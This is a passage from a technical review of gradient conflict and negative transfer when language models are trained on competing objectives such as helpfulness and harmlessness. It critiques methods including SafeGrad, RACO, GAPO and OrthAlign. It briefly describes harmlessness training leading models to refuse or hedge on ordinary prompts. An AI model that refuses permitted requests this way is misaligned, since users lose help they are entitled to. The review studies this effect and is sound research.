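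The cosine between two random directions is typically about 0.003 in size for an adapter with 98,000 weights and about 0.00001 for a model with 7 billion. Even a cosine of −0.02 between two of the adapter's gradients is therefore about six times the typical random size. Real gradients tend to concentrate in fewer directions than random ones, so the right comparison is with gradients from unrelated data or shuffled labels.

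Noise also pulls the cosine towards zero. Each measurement uses a small batch of examples, so the measured gradient is the true gradient plus an error. Suppose two true gradients are exactly opposed, and each batch adds an independent error three times as long as the true gradient. If the errors are perpendicular to the true gradients and to each other, the measured cosine is −0.1, which makes a complete conflict look like near-independence. Averaging many such cosines makes the estimate steadier but leaves it at −0.1. Averaging the gradients over many batches before computing the cosine would reduce the bias.

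A single cosine for the whole network can also hide conflicts in parts of it. If the gradients are equally large in two halves of the network, with a cosine of +0.5 in one half and −0.5 in the other, the overall cosine is zero. Hoang and colleagues fine-tuned language models on eight languages and found that conflicts between languages were often concentrated in a few layers, particularly early or late ones.

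### Does conflict predict negative transfer?

The idea of negative transfer is older than the focus on gradients. Zhang, Deng and colleagues (2020), in *A Survey on Negative Transfer*, trace the first study to 2005 and give a formal measure, the negative transfer gap:

$$\text{gap} = \epsilon_T(\theta(S,T)) - \epsilon_T(\theta(\emptyset,T))$$

Here $\epsilon_T$ is the error on unseen examples of the target task $T$. The first term is the error of an algorithm $\theta$ that learns from both $T$ and another data source $S$, and the second is its error without $S$. Transfer is negative if the gap is positive. The survey lists four likely contributors: a difference between the two data distributions, the transfer algorithm, poor source data and poor target data. Gradient conflict is at most one part of the transfer algorithm's contribution.

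The gap concerns unseen examples, whereas a gradient describes the loss on training examples. A step that raises the training loss can therefore still improve the model. In *ForkMerge*, Jiang, Chen and colleagues (2023) tested whether this matters in practice, using a ResNet-18 image classifier and DomainNet, a collection of images in different styles. The target task was classifying paintings in one experiment and quick sketches in another, with the remaining styles as extra training tasks. They repeatedly took one step on the combined loss from the same point midway through training, changing the weights on the extra tasks each time. They compared the cosine between the tasks' gradients with the change in accuracy on held-out images.

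Gradient conflict and negative transfer were not strongly correlated, and negative transfer was sometimes worse when the gradients were closely aligned. Jiang and colleagues then replaced the extra tasks with weight decay, a standard penalty on large weights. Its gradient often opposes the target task's because fitting the training data can require large weights. Weight decay still improved held-out accuracy by reducing overfitting. One step is a short test, but it shows that conflict can be harmless or even useful.

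They propose instead that negative transfer becomes likely when the extra data make the training set less like the test set. Adding a moderate amount of the other image styles made the classifier more confident and more accurate on test paintings, while adding too much lowered both. For sketches, any amount hurt. They therefore distinguish weak negative transfer, which a better weight on the extra task can prevent, from strong negative transfer, which no positive weight can prevent.

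This explanation could apply to the drop in helpfulness accuracy. Attempts to provoke harmful replies are unlike ordinary requests, so adding them makes the training data less like the ordinary test questions. A comparison at a single data mixture can't show whether the drop was weak or strong.

In *Can Optimization Trajectories Explain Multi-Task Transfer?*, Mueller, Dredze and Andrews (2024) tracked models throughout training in four image settings and one set of language tasks. In one experiment, they split a set of clothing photographs into two halves of 25,000. Training on both halves helped the model classify the first half, but when they shuffled the labels of the second half, joint training made the model worse at classifying the first.

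They compared models at the same training loss to rule out the possibility that one was less accurate only because it had trained less well. The accuracy gap between joint and single-task training was already visible when the training loss was more than a thousand times its final value. If conflict reduced accuracy by stopping training too early, the gap should have appeared only near the end.

They also looked for a link through the shape of the loss surface. On CIFAR-100, an image dataset they divided into 20 classification tasks, joint training lowered accuracy by 8.8 points on fruit and vegetables but raised it by 3.5 points on fish. In both cases it led to a sharper solution, where small changes to the weights raise the loss more. Sharpness therefore couldn't explain why one task gained and the other lost.

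In the most direct test, Mueller and colleagues kept the target task fixed and varied the tasks trained with it. They trained each of three CIFAR-100 tasks with random sets of others, for a total of 2, 5, 10 or 20 tasks. More gradient conflict was associated with a sharper solution and less consistent gradients across examples, but it had almost no correlation with test accuracy. Accuracy on the fish task was highest when it was trained with the set of tasks whose gradients agreed least with its own.

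This result is less decisive than it seems because of the study's measure of conflict, which is the cosine between the target task's gradient and the sum of all the tasks' gradients, including the target's own. If $K$ equally large gradients are all perpendicular, that cosine is $1/\sqrt{K}$, which is 0.71 for two tasks and 0.22 for twenty. A low value can therefore result from having many tasks, even if none of them opposes the target. The study is good evidence against using this measure to predict transfer, but weaker evidence that direct opposition between two tasks is harmless.

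In an earlier study, *Do Text-to-Text Multi-Task Learners Suffer from Task Conflict?* (2022), Mueller, Andrews and Dredze tested whether the amount of weight sharing matters in language models. They fine-tuned T5, which has an encoder that reads text and a decoder that writes it. One version shared the encoder across tasks but gave each task its own decoder. Another shared all the weights and identified the task through words in the prompt. Separate decoders should have helped if sharing weights were the main problem.

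On GLUE, a set of language-understanding tests, the fully shared model averaged 75.6 and the one with separate decoders averaged 73.2. On DecaNLP, a more varied set, they scored 60.5 and 57.4. The largest differences partly reflect how the decoders were pre-trained. For example, starting the separate decoders from scratch improved their results on judging whether sentences are grammatical. Separate decoders did slightly better on translation. Mostly the same tasks gained or lost from joint training across designs, even though the designs differed in how much their gradients conflicted.

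### Special optimisers against a tuned sum

If conflict caused most negative transfer, methods that remove it should beat a plain sum of losses. Many papers have reported that they do. Kurin and colleagues repeated the comparison with equal care for both approaches, giving the plain sum the usual protections against overfitting, such as weight penalties, dropout (randomly switching off parts of the network) and early stopping. They tested it against methods including PCGrad and MGDA on digit recognition, 40 attributes of celebrity photographs, street scenes and simulated robot control.

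No special method consistently beat simply adding up the task losses. On the celebrity photographs, PCGrad took about 35 times as long per pass through the data as training on the sum. On a set of 50 robot tasks, training on the sum took about 15 hours, while PCGrad and MGDA each took more than a week.

Kurin and colleagues suggest that the special methods had looked good because they also limit overfitting. PCGrad and MGDA can stop before the summed loss reaches its minimum, much as early stopping does. In the celebrity experiment without protection against overfitting, the plain sum and most of the special methods quickly drove every task's training loss towards its lowest possible value. One network could fit all 40 tasks, so the hard part was doing well on new photographs. A network trained on contradictory value labels could not fit them all.

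In *Do Current Multi-Task Optimization Methods in Deep Learning Even Help?*, Xin, Ghorbani and colleagues (2022) trained translation models on two competing tasks, English to French and English to Chinese, and varied the share of French examples from 10 to 90 percent. The results formed a Pareto front. PCGrad, MGDA and three other multi-task optimization methods all reached points on that same front, so a suitable mixture of data gave the same results. The weights these methods assigned to the two languages barely changed in most runs.

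The two papers explain the earlier claims slightly differently. Kurin and colleagues emphasise overfitting, and show that weighting the tasks equally is enough once the model has adequate protection against it. Xin and colleagues argue that the special methods usually reach other points on the same trade-off curve, and that earlier baselines had too little tuning. In their runs, a slight change to a coarse grid of learning rates moved the best result six to seven times as much as a change of random seed. An improvement that appears across repeated runs with new seeds could therefore still come from a lucky learning rate.

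Theory supports the tuned sum if the losses are convex, meaning that a straight line between any two points on a loss's graph never passes below the graph. Every point on the Pareto front then minimises some weighted sum of the losses. The sibling question meets this condition when the model's only adjustable quantity is its probability of saying "tell", so a developer can reach any split by changing the weights in the sum. The losses of a full neural network aren't convex, so this guarantee doesn't apply and a weighted sum might miss some good compromises, though the translation experiments showed no sign of this.

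Another pair of languages, with 41 million French examples and only 610,000 Romanian ones, shows why the weights need tuning. A single setting, with weights of about 0.3 and 0.7, did best on test data for both languages. The special methods stayed close to equal weights and did significantly worse. A joint model at one arbitrary setting is therefore a weak baseline, and tuning the mixture could remove an apparent advantage for separate modules.

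### Newer evidence for local interference

Two 2026 papers on language models give stronger evidence for interference. Hoang and colleagues translated 1,630 English training examples into seven other languages and fine-tuned four models on all eight languages. They applied PCGrad, MGDA or CAGrad separately within blocks of the network's weights. Each block can then balance the languages' gradients differently, and the computer never has to store a full gradient for every language.

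They compared the results with ordinary fine-tuning and with a stricter baseline that included every language equally in each step. These are average scores on reading, reasoning and knowledge tests in the eight languages:

| Model | Before fine-tuning | Ordinary | Balanced | PCGrad | MGDA | CAGrad |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | 38.8 | 44.0 | 45.3 | 46.9 | 46.8 | 46.2 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 43.5 | 44.7 | 46.1 | 46.9 | 47.2 | 47.3 |
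| Qwen3-4B | 63.4 | 62.0 | 62.2 | 64.0 | 63.6 | 64.0 |
| Qwen3-8B | 68.4 | 67.6 | 68.1 | 69.2 | 69.3 | 69.5 |

The gains over the balanced baseline range from 0.8 to 1.8 points, and from 0.9 to 2.7 points on five languages absent from the fine-tuning data. In a separate experiment on translation into English, the best method beat ordinary fine-tuning by 3.1 to 4.3 points, while balancing the languages made almost no difference.

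The improvement is consistent, but it doesn't seem to come from working block by block. Hoang and colleagues also applied each method to the whole network at once, and every version beat the balanced baseline. Averaged over the three methods, the block-by-block version was 0.3 to 0.5 points better than the whole-network version on Qwen3-4B and practically equal to it on Qwen3-8B. The main benefit of using blocks was a reduction of about 29 percent in peak memory use.

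The older objections still apply to this comparison. The balanced baseline weighted all languages equally, and Hoang and colleagues did not try other weights, so a tuned sum might have closed the gap. Both Qwen models also scored lower after ordinary fine-tuning than before it, so part of the special methods' advantage was that they did less damage to what the model could already do. Stopping training earlier might have prevented some of that damage too, but all the results come from the final checkpoint, after three passes through the data.

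Li, Sen and colleagues (2026), in *Decoupling Internal Representational Changes and Causal Importance in Fine-Tuned Large Language Models*, looked for interference in a model's internal parts instead of its gradients. They fine-tuned four models, from GPT-2 Small (124 million parameters) to Llama-2-7B, on sentiment classification, question answering and translation. For each task, they hid important information in the input, such as the word "tedious" in a film review. They estimated how much the resulting change in each internal connection affected the answer, and kept the 400 connections with the largest effects.

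Replacing these connections' signals with those from the damaged input cut performance by 79 to 86 percent, compared with 44 to 67 percent for 400 random connections. Li and colleagues then fine-tuned a model on one task, tested it on a different kind of task, and compared the decline in performance with the overlap between the two tasks' important connections. Across 24 pairs of datasets per model, they report that performance declined more when the overlap was greater in all four models.

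The pair-by-pair figures in the paper's appendix are less uniform. If all of them are declines, their correlation with overlap is about 0.55 for Qwen2-0.5B, 0.26 for Llama-3.2-1B, and −0.28 for Llama-2-7B, the largest model. For GPT-2 Small it is close to zero, although the paper reports 0.5. The figures therefore support overlap as a predictor only for Qwen2-0.5B and, weakly, for Llama-3.2-1B.

An intervention gives stronger evidence than a correlation. Li and colleagues froze the components that two tasks shared, fine-tuned the rest of the model on the first task and tested it on the second. They tried nine combinations on Llama-3.2-1B and Qwen2-0.5B, and in every one the second task's score was 2 to 84 percent higher than after ordinary fine-tuning. Protecting shared components can therefore reduce the damage one task does to another, as parameter interference predicts.

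This experiment trained models on one task at a time, so it measured forgetting. Joint training might have prevented much of that forgetting because it would have kept training the models on the second task. Li and colleagues also don't report results from freezing an equal number of random components, or how well the partly frozen models learned the first task. Freezing more weights makes a model change less, so some of the recovery could have come from learning less of the new task.

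## What gradients show when models are trained on competing values

Values can also damage each other when a model learns them one after another. Bhandari and colleagues trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct with DPO on one preference objective and then on another. During the second stage, they measured whether the two objectives' gradients opposed each other. They used LoRA adapters with about 84 million trainable weights and tested four pairs of objectives, each in both orders.

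Two pairs combined helpfulness with harmlessness, one using data from HH-RLHF and the other from PKU-SafeRLHF. A third, from HelpSteer2, combined verbosity with coherence. The last combined instruction-following with honesty, which mostly reward the same answers, and came from UltraFeedback, a dataset of model-written answers rated on several qualities.

### One value after another

The main measure is the reward margin, which is $\beta$ (0.3 here) times how much training has widened the gap in log-probability between preferred and rejected answers. The starting model therefore scores 0. Accuracy is the share of pairs for which the gap widened, so 50 percent is neutral.

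On HH-RLHF, helpfulness training raised the helpful margin to 0.731. Harmlessness training then cut it to 0.228 and lowered accuracy from 66.1 to 55.4 percent. When harmlessness training came first, helpfulness training then cut the harmless margin from 0.925 to 0.707 and lowered accuracy from 67.0 to 61.4 percent.

This looks like forgetting, but much the same thing happens to a model with nothing to forget. When Bhandari and colleagues trained the starting model on harmlessness alone, its helpful margin fell to −0.508. Adding that to 0.731 gives 0.223, almost exactly the margin they found after both stages. The same sum works fairly well for the other runs:

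| Order of training | Earlier objective's margin after stage 1 | Effect of the later objective alone | Sum | Actual margin after stage 2 | Gradient cosine |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Helpful, then harmless (HH-RLHF) | 0.731 | −0.508 | 0.223 | 0.228 | −0.007 |
| Harmless, then helpful (HH-RLHF) | 0.925 | −0.362 | 0.563 | 0.707 | −0.004 |
| Verbosity, then coherence | 4.048 | −0.363 | 3.685 | 3.776 | 0.000 |
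| Coherence, then verbosity | 0.925 | −0.005 | 0.920 | 0.720 | −0.002 |
| Helpful, then harmless (PKU-SafeRLHF) | 0.622 | +0.761 | 1.383 | 1.230 | +0.028 |
| Harmless, then helpful (PKU-SafeRLHF) | 14.071 | +1.318 | 15.389 | 16.930 | −0.003 |
| Instruction-following, then honesty | 8.195 | +6.152 | 14.347 | 15.114 | +0.004 |
| Honesty, then instruction-following | 5.331 | +7.471 | 12.802 | 13.114 | −0.001 |

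The sum matches the direction of the change in all eight runs. The later dataset therefore has roughly the same effect on the earlier objective as it would have had on the starting model. Training on either objective lowers the other's margin in HH-RLHF, but in UltraFeedback it raises the other's margin so much that honesty training alone brings instruction-following accuracy to 85.8 percent, slightly above the 85.1 percent from training on instruction-following.

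None of the training sets contains the same pair of answers with opposite labels, and the two halves of HH-RLHF share less than 1 percent of their prompts. One model could in principle satisfy both halves, so the damage comes from parameter interference rather than conflicting objectives. The interference plausibly happens through style, since a model that learns to refuse or hedge on dangerous prompts may start doing so on ordinary ones.

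The PKU-SafeRLHF results show why one measure isn't enough. The harmlessness margin is very large because many pairs contrast a refusal with a plainly unsafe answer, and helpfulness training raised it further. When harmlessness was trained second, the helpful margin doubled, but helpful accuracy fell from 67.3 to 57.4 percent. Some pairs must have gained a lot while many others fell below where they started.

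The damage on HH-RLHF was also uneven. When the model was trained on harmlessness after helpfulness, only 39 percent of the helpfulness pairs improved, judged by average log-probability per token. The quarter of pairs on which the model was initially most confident worsened the most, and the least confident quarter hardly changed. On UltraFeedback, the most confident quarter improved the most.

### What the near-zero cosines can show

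Bhandari and colleagues compared the current gradient with the earlier objective's gradient on a fixed batch at five to eight points in each second stage of training. The average cosine similarities ranged from −0.007 to +0.028. The researchers conclude that direct opposition between the gradients is probably not the main cause of the changes, which could also come from no longer training on the earlier data. They call this evidence suggestive because it covers only the LoRA weights.

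Even that may be too strong, because the same measurement failed to detect that the two objectives helped each other. Honesty training raised the instruction-following margin from 8.2 to 15.1, so its steps must on balance have pointed in a direction that helped instruction-following, yet the cosine was only +0.004. In the other order, the help was just as clear, but the cosine was −0.001. A near-zero cosine therefore doesn't rule out opposition between objectives that harm each other.

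Noise is a likely reason the measured cosine is so close to zero. If batch noise made each measured gradient about 8.5 times as long as the true one, a true cosine of −0.5 would be measured as −0.007. A cosine of −0.007 is still about 60 times the typical size for two random directions in a space this large. Judging how much opposition it reflects also requires the cosine between two batches of the *same* objective, which is missing. If that were only 0.01, −0.007 would be serious opposition. The optimiser may add to the problem, since common optimisers rescale the gradient before taking the step.

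Bhandari and colleagues also compared the direction of the second-stage update with the adapter left by the first stage, and again found angles of about 90 degrees. This adds very little, because nearly all of that adapter was its random starting point, and any update would look perpendicular to that. The software library they used normally starts a LoRA adapter with random numbers in one of its two matrices and zeros in the other. For an adapter of this size, the random numbers alone have a total length of about 48.9, and the adapters' measured lengths after the first stage were 48.8 to 49.4.

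### Where gradients do oppose each other

Yi, Li and colleagues (2025), in *SafeGrad*, found clearer opposition in a different setting. They studied companies that let customers fine-tune a model on their own data, which may include harmful examples. They measured the cosine between the gradient of the customer's data and the gradient of a small safety dataset, while varying the harmful share:

| Harmful share of customer's data | 0% | 25% | 50% | 75% | 100% |
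|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cosine with safety gradient | 0.02 | −0.05 | −0.09 | −0.13 | −0.16 |

The harmful and safety examples come from the same enriched version of BeaverTails, but the harmful ones show compliance with dangerous requests and the safety ones show refusals. The two objectives therefore train nearly opposite behaviour on the same kind of prompt, which is close to objective conflict. The cosine still only reaches −0.16, which is further evidence that measured cosines understate how strongly two objectives conflict.

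Gradients can also oppose each other in only some parts of a model. Cai, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *Safety-Utility Conflicts Are Not Global*, looked for this opposition in individual attention heads, the parallel units that each layer of a model uses to draw information from other words in the text. For each head, they computed the cosine between a safety gradient, from 500 harmful prompts, and an ability gradient, from 500 questions in MMLU, a broad test of knowledge. They then sorted the heads into four equal groups.

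For Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, the four groups' scores convert to average cosines of −0.26, −0.04, +0.10 and +0.34, which average about +0.04. The cosine for all the heads together would differ somewhat because it would give more weight to heads with large gradients. Still, these figures show how gradients can look neutral across a whole network while clearly opposing each other in some parts of it. The same pattern appears in Qwen2.5-7B and Mistral-7B.

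To find out whether this matters, Cai and colleagues multiplied each head's opposition score by a measure of its importance. They switched off one head at a time and recorded how much ability and safety changed, so a head scores high if its gradients conflict and the model needs it more for general ability than for safety. They then trained the models for safety on 10,000 examples, changing only one group of heads at a time. These are average scores for general ability, with safety in brackets:

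| Heads trained | Llama | Qwen | Mistral |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 66.1 (67.2) | 76.9 (57.3) | 35.5 (50.1) |
| All | 36.8 (90.6) | 49.9 (88.7) | 26.1 (73.0) |
| Random quarter | 57.8 (94.4) | 70.5 (78.6) | 30.9 (66.1) |
| Highest-scoring quarter | 56.0 (91.8) | 54.8 (77.3) | 19.3 (70.2) |
| Lowest-scoring quarter | 61.3 (92.6) | 73.3 (81.5) | 32.5 (65.1) |

The choice of which heads to train matters, especially in Qwen and Mistral. But training only a random quarter of the heads recovers 72 percent of the ability that Llama loses when all its heads are trained, and training the best quarter recovers 84 percent, so most of the benefit for Llama comes from changing fewer weights.

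The cosine alone was also a poor guide. When Cai and colleagues grouped Llama's heads only by how strongly the gradients opposed each other, MMLU accuracy was 53.6 percent after training the most opposed quarter and 53.1 percent after training the least opposed. The combined score was a much better guide, though each correlation rests on four groups. Which heads appeared to conflict also depended on the test used to define ability. When school mathematics problems replaced MMLU, the lowest-scoring quarter was no longer the best one to train. All of these results concern conflict between safety and general ability, so they don't show that two values conflict in particular heads.

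These findings are compatible. Training on HH-RLHF never rewards opposite answers to the same prompt, so its gradients should look more like those of the clean customer data than those of the harmful data. In a figure for the whole adapter, agreement in some parts can cancel opposition in others, and noise shrinks whatever is left. Training still damages helpfulness, because hundreds of steps that each reduce it slightly can add up to a large loss.

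### Projecting away the harmful part

Several methods try to remove the conflict during training. SafeGrad uses a one-sided version of PCGrad's projection. It removes any part of the customer's gradient that opposes the safety gradient, then adds the whole safety gradient, multiplied by a weight $\rho$.

To a first approximation, training on the customer's data can then no longer raise the safety loss. This gives safety priority, which is reasonable when the opposing data are malicious but less so when they express another group's values.

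Yi and colleagues compared SafeGrad with mixing 100 safety examples into the customer's 1,000 examples. With 5 percent harmful data, both methods kept unsafe responses to about 3 percent. With 25 percent harmful data, the rate was 37.5 percent for mixing and 4.2 percent for SafeGrad. Accuracy on the customer's task was almost the same for both methods.

The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the projection. SafeGrad takes a safety batch at every step and gives it as much weight as the customer's batch ($\rho = 1$). If the 100 examples are mixed in once, they make up only 9 percent of the data. SafeGrad also trains the model to match the original model's full output probabilities on the safety prompts, which provides more information than a set of refusals. A weighted sum with the same safety loss and a tuned $\rho$ would be a fairer baseline.

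### RACO: a correction limited by the user's weights

Chen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Reward-free Alignment for Conflicting Objectives*, adapt CAGrad to preference data. Their method, RACO, starts from weights $w_i$ that say how much the user cares about each objective:

1. Form the ordinary weighted gradient, $g_0 = \sum_i w_i g_i$.
2. Use CAGrad's rule to find weights $p_i$ for a correction that favours whichever objective $g_0$ serves worst.
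3. Clip each of these to the user's weight, $\tilde p_i = \min(p_i, w_i)$, and combine the gradients as $\tilde G = \sum_i \tilde p_i g_i$.
4. Step against $g_0 + c\,\|g_0\|\,\tilde G / \|\tilde G\|$, where $c$ sets the size of the correction.

The clipping stops the correction from overruling the user. Take the earlier two-weight model, with gradients $(-2, 0)$ for A and $(2, -2)$ for B, and suppose the user weights A at 0.7 and B at 0.3. With $c = 0.5$, CAGrad's correction puts 0.2 on A and 0.8 on B, and clipping lowers the 0.8 to 0.3. For a very small step, the losses fall at these rates:

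| Update | A's loss | B's loss | Weighted loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain weighted sum | 1.60 | −0.40 (rises) | 1.00 |
| CAGrad | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| RACO | 1.28 | 0.86 | 1.16 |

CAGrad treats the two objectives equally, against the user's wishes. RACO still helps both but favours A.

The difference is less clear over a whole run. Chen and colleagues prove that, with exact gradients and a small enough step size, RACO can converge only to critical points of the plain weighted loss, where its gradient is zero. If RACO gets better results, it must have reached a better critical point or made more progress in a limited number of steps.

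One of their tests shows the limits of any such method. They trained models to summarise Reddit posts, with one objective rewarding quality and the other brevity. On 60 percent of the pairs, the better summary was also the longer one, so the two objectives had opposite labels. They scored each objective by $\sigma$ of the gap in log-probability between its preferred and rejected summaries. On an opposed pair, the two scores add up to 1 whatever the model does. Both scores can rise together only on the other 40 percent of pairs, so the two averages can't add up to more than 1.4 if the test pairs have the same mix.

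With a weight of 0.8 on quality, RACO improved both quality and brevity, while the plain weighted loss and AMoPO, another reward-free method, did not improve brevity. Across five weight settings, RACO had the best trade-off curve on both Qwen3-4B and Llama-3.1-8B. On BeaverTails, with equal weights on helpfulness and harmlessness, RACO improved the answers of only some models. GPT-5.1 rated its answers better than the two baselines' in 47 to 71 percent of comparisons, depending on the model and the baseline.

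Chen and colleagues trained the weighted baseline with the same five sets of weights, which traced out its trade-off. They also searched for the best $c$ for each model family, settling on values from 0.4 to 0.8, but they describe no matching search over the baseline's learning rate or training length in the main text. In older experiments, a tuned sum caught up with the special optimisers, so without that search the size of RACO's advantage is uncertain.

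### GAPO: gradients of equal length

Li, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Gradient-Adaptive Policy Optimization*, start from MGDA, which improves every objective at the same rate. That can hold back an objective with a lot left to learn. Their method, GAPO, rescales the gradients before looking for the shortest weighted average:

$$\min_{\alpha}\ \Big\|\sum_i \alpha_i \frac{g_i}{\|g_i\|^p}\Big\|^2, \qquad \alpha_i \ge 0,\quad \sum_i \alpha_i = 1$$

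The model then moves along that average. Each objective improves at a rate proportional to $\|g_i\|^p$, so objectives with larger gradients improve faster. A variant, P-GAPO, skips the minimisation. It scales each gradient to length 1, then adds them using weights the user chooses.

With two objectives and $p = 1$, the minimisation always gives the rescaled gradients equal weight, because the shortest weighted average of two vectors of equal length weights them equally. GAPO is then a sum whose weights depend on the original gradients' lengths and not on the angle between them. An appendix formula for the update applies the $\alpha_i$ to the original losses without rescaling. Read literally, that formula makes GAPO with $p = 1$ the ordinary sum with equal weights.

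Li and colleagues trained Mistral-7B by reinforcement learning on PKU-SafeRLHF. To save memory, they computed the weights from the gradients of the last layer only. These are the average scores on that dataset's test prompts, from the same reward models that guided the training:

| Training | Helpfulness | Harmlessness |
|---|---|---|
| Before reinforcement learning | 2.33 | 1.78 |
| Helpfulness only | 9.52 | −11.77 |
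| Harmlessness only | −7.21 | 13.05 |
| MGDA | 7.34 | 5.94 |
| GAPO, $p = 1$ | 7.48 | 7.92 |
| GAPO, $p = 2$ | 7.67 | 6.81 |

GAPO generally scores lower than a single-objective model on that model's own objective, so some negative transfer remains. But on prompts from HH-RLHF, GAPO with $p = 1$ scored 12.56 for helpfulness, compared with 9.44 for the model trained on helpfulness alone.

Li and colleagues compared P-GAPO with a plain weighted reward at helpfulness weights of 0.2, 0.4, 0.6 and 0.8. P-GAPO mostly did better at the balanced weights (0.4 and 0.6) and slightly worse at the lopsided ones (0.2 and 0.8). They varied the baseline's weights but otherwise gave every method the same training settings, so the baseline was only partly tuned. Rescaling the gradients also changes what a given weight means, which makes comparisons at matching weights hard to interpret.

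### OrthAlign: keeping updates in unused directions

Lin, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *OrthAlign*, train the objectives one after another, usually with harmlessness first, and restrict where the later training can go. A standard matrix decomposition splits the harmlessness adapter into perpendicular directions, ranked by strength. The strongest ones carry what the adapter learned. OrthAlign selects $k$ of the unused directions as columns of a matrix $\hat U$ and projects the new objective's gradient onto them:

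$$\Delta W_{\text{new}} = \hat U \hat U^{\top}\, \nabla_W L_{\text{new}}$$

To choose $k$, the algorithm boosts the unused directions to the average strength of the used ones and checks how far the reward on harmlessness data shifts. It takes the largest $k$ that keeps the shift within a set tolerance. By default, at least two-thirds of the reward must remain.

Lin and colleagues compared OrthAlign with ordinary DPO. The first number in each cell is the percentage of responses to harmful prompts that were harmless, and the second is the win rate for helpfulness:

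| Model and helpfulness data | DPO | OrthAlign |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3, UltraFeedback | 66.5 / 72.3 | 88.1 / 69.9 |
| Llama-3, HelpSteer2 | 71.2 / 59.2 | 93.8 / 65.7 |
| Mistral, UltraFeedback | 51.0 / 74.2 | 80.6 / 72.2 |
| Mistral, HelpSteer2 | 45.1 / 69.1 | 90.3 / 63.1 |

Harmlessness improves by 22 to 45 points, but helpfulness falls in three of the four cases. This is the expected result if the restriction mainly protects the first objective by limiting how much the model learns of the second. Harmlessness also fits this explanation in a test of different values of $k$, dropping from 93.8 percent with 12 directions to 81.3 percent with 26. But helpfulness barely changed from 14 directions upwards, so the restriction can protect harmlessness with little loss of helpfulness.

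None of the baselines uses a plain weighted loss. The closest is MODPO, a variant of DPO that builds the weights into its loss, but Lin and colleagues ran it only with equal weights and one learning rate. On Llama-3 with UltraFeedback, MODPO scored 49.5 for harmlessness and 79.0 for helpfulness. OrthAlign scored far higher on harmlessness but 9 points lower on helpfulness, so part of the difference could be that the two methods sit at different points on the same trade-off.

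The theory doesn't settle the matter either. Lin and colleagues describe the updates as mathematically non-interfering, but their proof assumes that the gradient of the safety score lies entirely within the protected directions. If it does, an update outside them has no first-order effect on safety by definition. The protected directions are the strongest ones in an adapter, and experiments would have to show whether they contain everything that safety depends on. Repeating the second stage with the same number of randomly chosen directions would show how much of the protection comes from choosing unused directions and how much from training the new objective in fewer directions.

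## Model size and competition for capacity

OrthAlign can protect harmlessness only if the model has unused directions in which to learn helpfulness. If values interfere because models have too few of these directions, the interference should disappear in larger models, and only small models would need separate modules.

### Which features a network keeps

Huang and colleagues study this shortage in a simple network that keeps the features with the highest utility, defined as a task's frequency times how much of the task the feature explains. A shared encoder compresses each input into a short list of numbers, whose length is the network's width, and each task has its own decoder that turns the list into an answer. The task is always specified, and the tasks never contradict each other, so they compete only for width.

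The table extends the earlier example of honesty and autonomy data to greater widths and, in its last row, to a slightly different mixture:

| Width | Autonomy's share of data | Features kept (honesty, autonomy) | Honesty left unlearned | Autonomy left unlearned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 5% | 4, 0 | 13% | 100% |
| 5 | 5% | 4, 1 | 13% | 39% |
| 10 | 5% | 8, 2 | 7% | 24% |
| 21 | 5% | 17, 4 | 3% | 13% |
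| 4 | 6% | 3, 1 | 17% | 39% |

At width 4 the network learns nothing about autonomy, even though it has a label for the task and a separate decoder. So telling a shared model whose values apply would not prevent this kind of loss. Raising autonomy's share from 5 to 6 percent helps autonomy as much as adding a fifth unit of width, but the network then no longer learns honesty's fourth feature. Huang and colleagues likewise suggest that showing a model more of a rare task may be more efficient than enlarging it.

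The ranking describes the best possible encoder. Huang and colleagues also explain why training doesn't hold on to anything else. Let $\delta$ be the part of the common tasks that the encoder has not yet captured, weighted by frequency, and let $\lambda_1$ be the largest utility among their features. The common tasks' gradient on the encoder has a length of at most

$$2\sqrt{\lambda_1\,\delta}$$

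Cutting $\delta$ to a quarter of its value halves this limit. A wide network can learn nearly everything about the common tasks. After that, training on them barely changes the encoder and no longer overwrites what it learns about rare tasks.

In a narrow network, a rare feature persists only if it has higher utility than the weakest common feature. At width 4, autonomy's best feature has slightly lower utility than honesty's fourth. A batch of autonomy examples can add the autonomy feature, but the honesty batches that follow remove it. At width 5, the autonomy feature stays because it competes with honesty's fifth feature, which has lower utility.

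Huang and colleagues confirmed the ranking by training networks of different widths on 32 such tasks. Narrow networks still did poorly on the rare tasks after training for ten times as long. The researchers also withheld one rare task for up to 1,280 steps at a time, then supplied all the missed examples in one batch to keep the task's overall frequency the same. Narrow networks learned some of the task from each batch and forgot nearly all of it before the next, while wide networks retained what they learned and built on it.

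### Rare tasks in real language models

To test the theory on real text, Huang and colleagues trained models from the open OLMo family of language models at five sizes, from 4 million to 4 billion parameters. They inserted examples of two artificial tasks into as many as 210 billion tokens (words or word fragments) of ordinary training text. Both tasks used secret numbers assigned to 100 random words. In one, the model had to identify which of two words had the lower number, and in the other it had to add the two words' numbers and discard any hundreds. The frequency of the task examples ranged from about 1,000 per batch to one every ten batches.

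Only the larger models learned the rarer tasks, and they also solved word pairs they had never seen. Spacing the same number of examples further apart made learning worse, as in the small networks. These results are good evidence that size helps a model retain rare material.

The evidence about gradients is weaker. Huang and colleagues selected the first-layer neurons that mattered most for the comparison task and measured the cosine between the gradient from ordinary text and the direction that would improve the task. The cosine averaged 0.10 in the 20-million-parameter model, with a spread of 0.09, and almost exactly zero in the 1-billion-parameter model, with a spread of 0.02. They interpret the higher figure as interference from random collisions between the two directions.

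But a cosine of +0.10 means that ordinary text slightly helped the task on average, so it isn't gradient conflict. Much of the narrower spread could also come from the large model's extra dimensions. Each of its layers represents a word with 2,048 numbers, compared with 192 in the small model. If the measurement used equally many neurons in both models and the gradients pointed in random directions, a spread of 0.09 would shrink to about 0.03. The theory predicts that the common tasks' gradient becomes shorter, but a cosine doesn't measure length.

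### Generalists and specialists

Embedding models turn an image, document or sentence into a list of numbers so that a search system can match queries to items. In *MoEMB*, Cui, Mishra and colleagues (2026) compared generalist models, trained on a full mixture of embedding tasks, with specialists trained on either image classification or image retrieval. The largest of their three models is a mixture of experts, in which a router sends each input through a few of many parallel modules. It has 35 billion parameters but uses only about 3 billion at a time.

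| Model | Generalist's loss on classification | Generalist's loss on retrieval | Average loss | Specialists' average score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2B | 4.16 | 1.89 | 3.02 | 66.88 |
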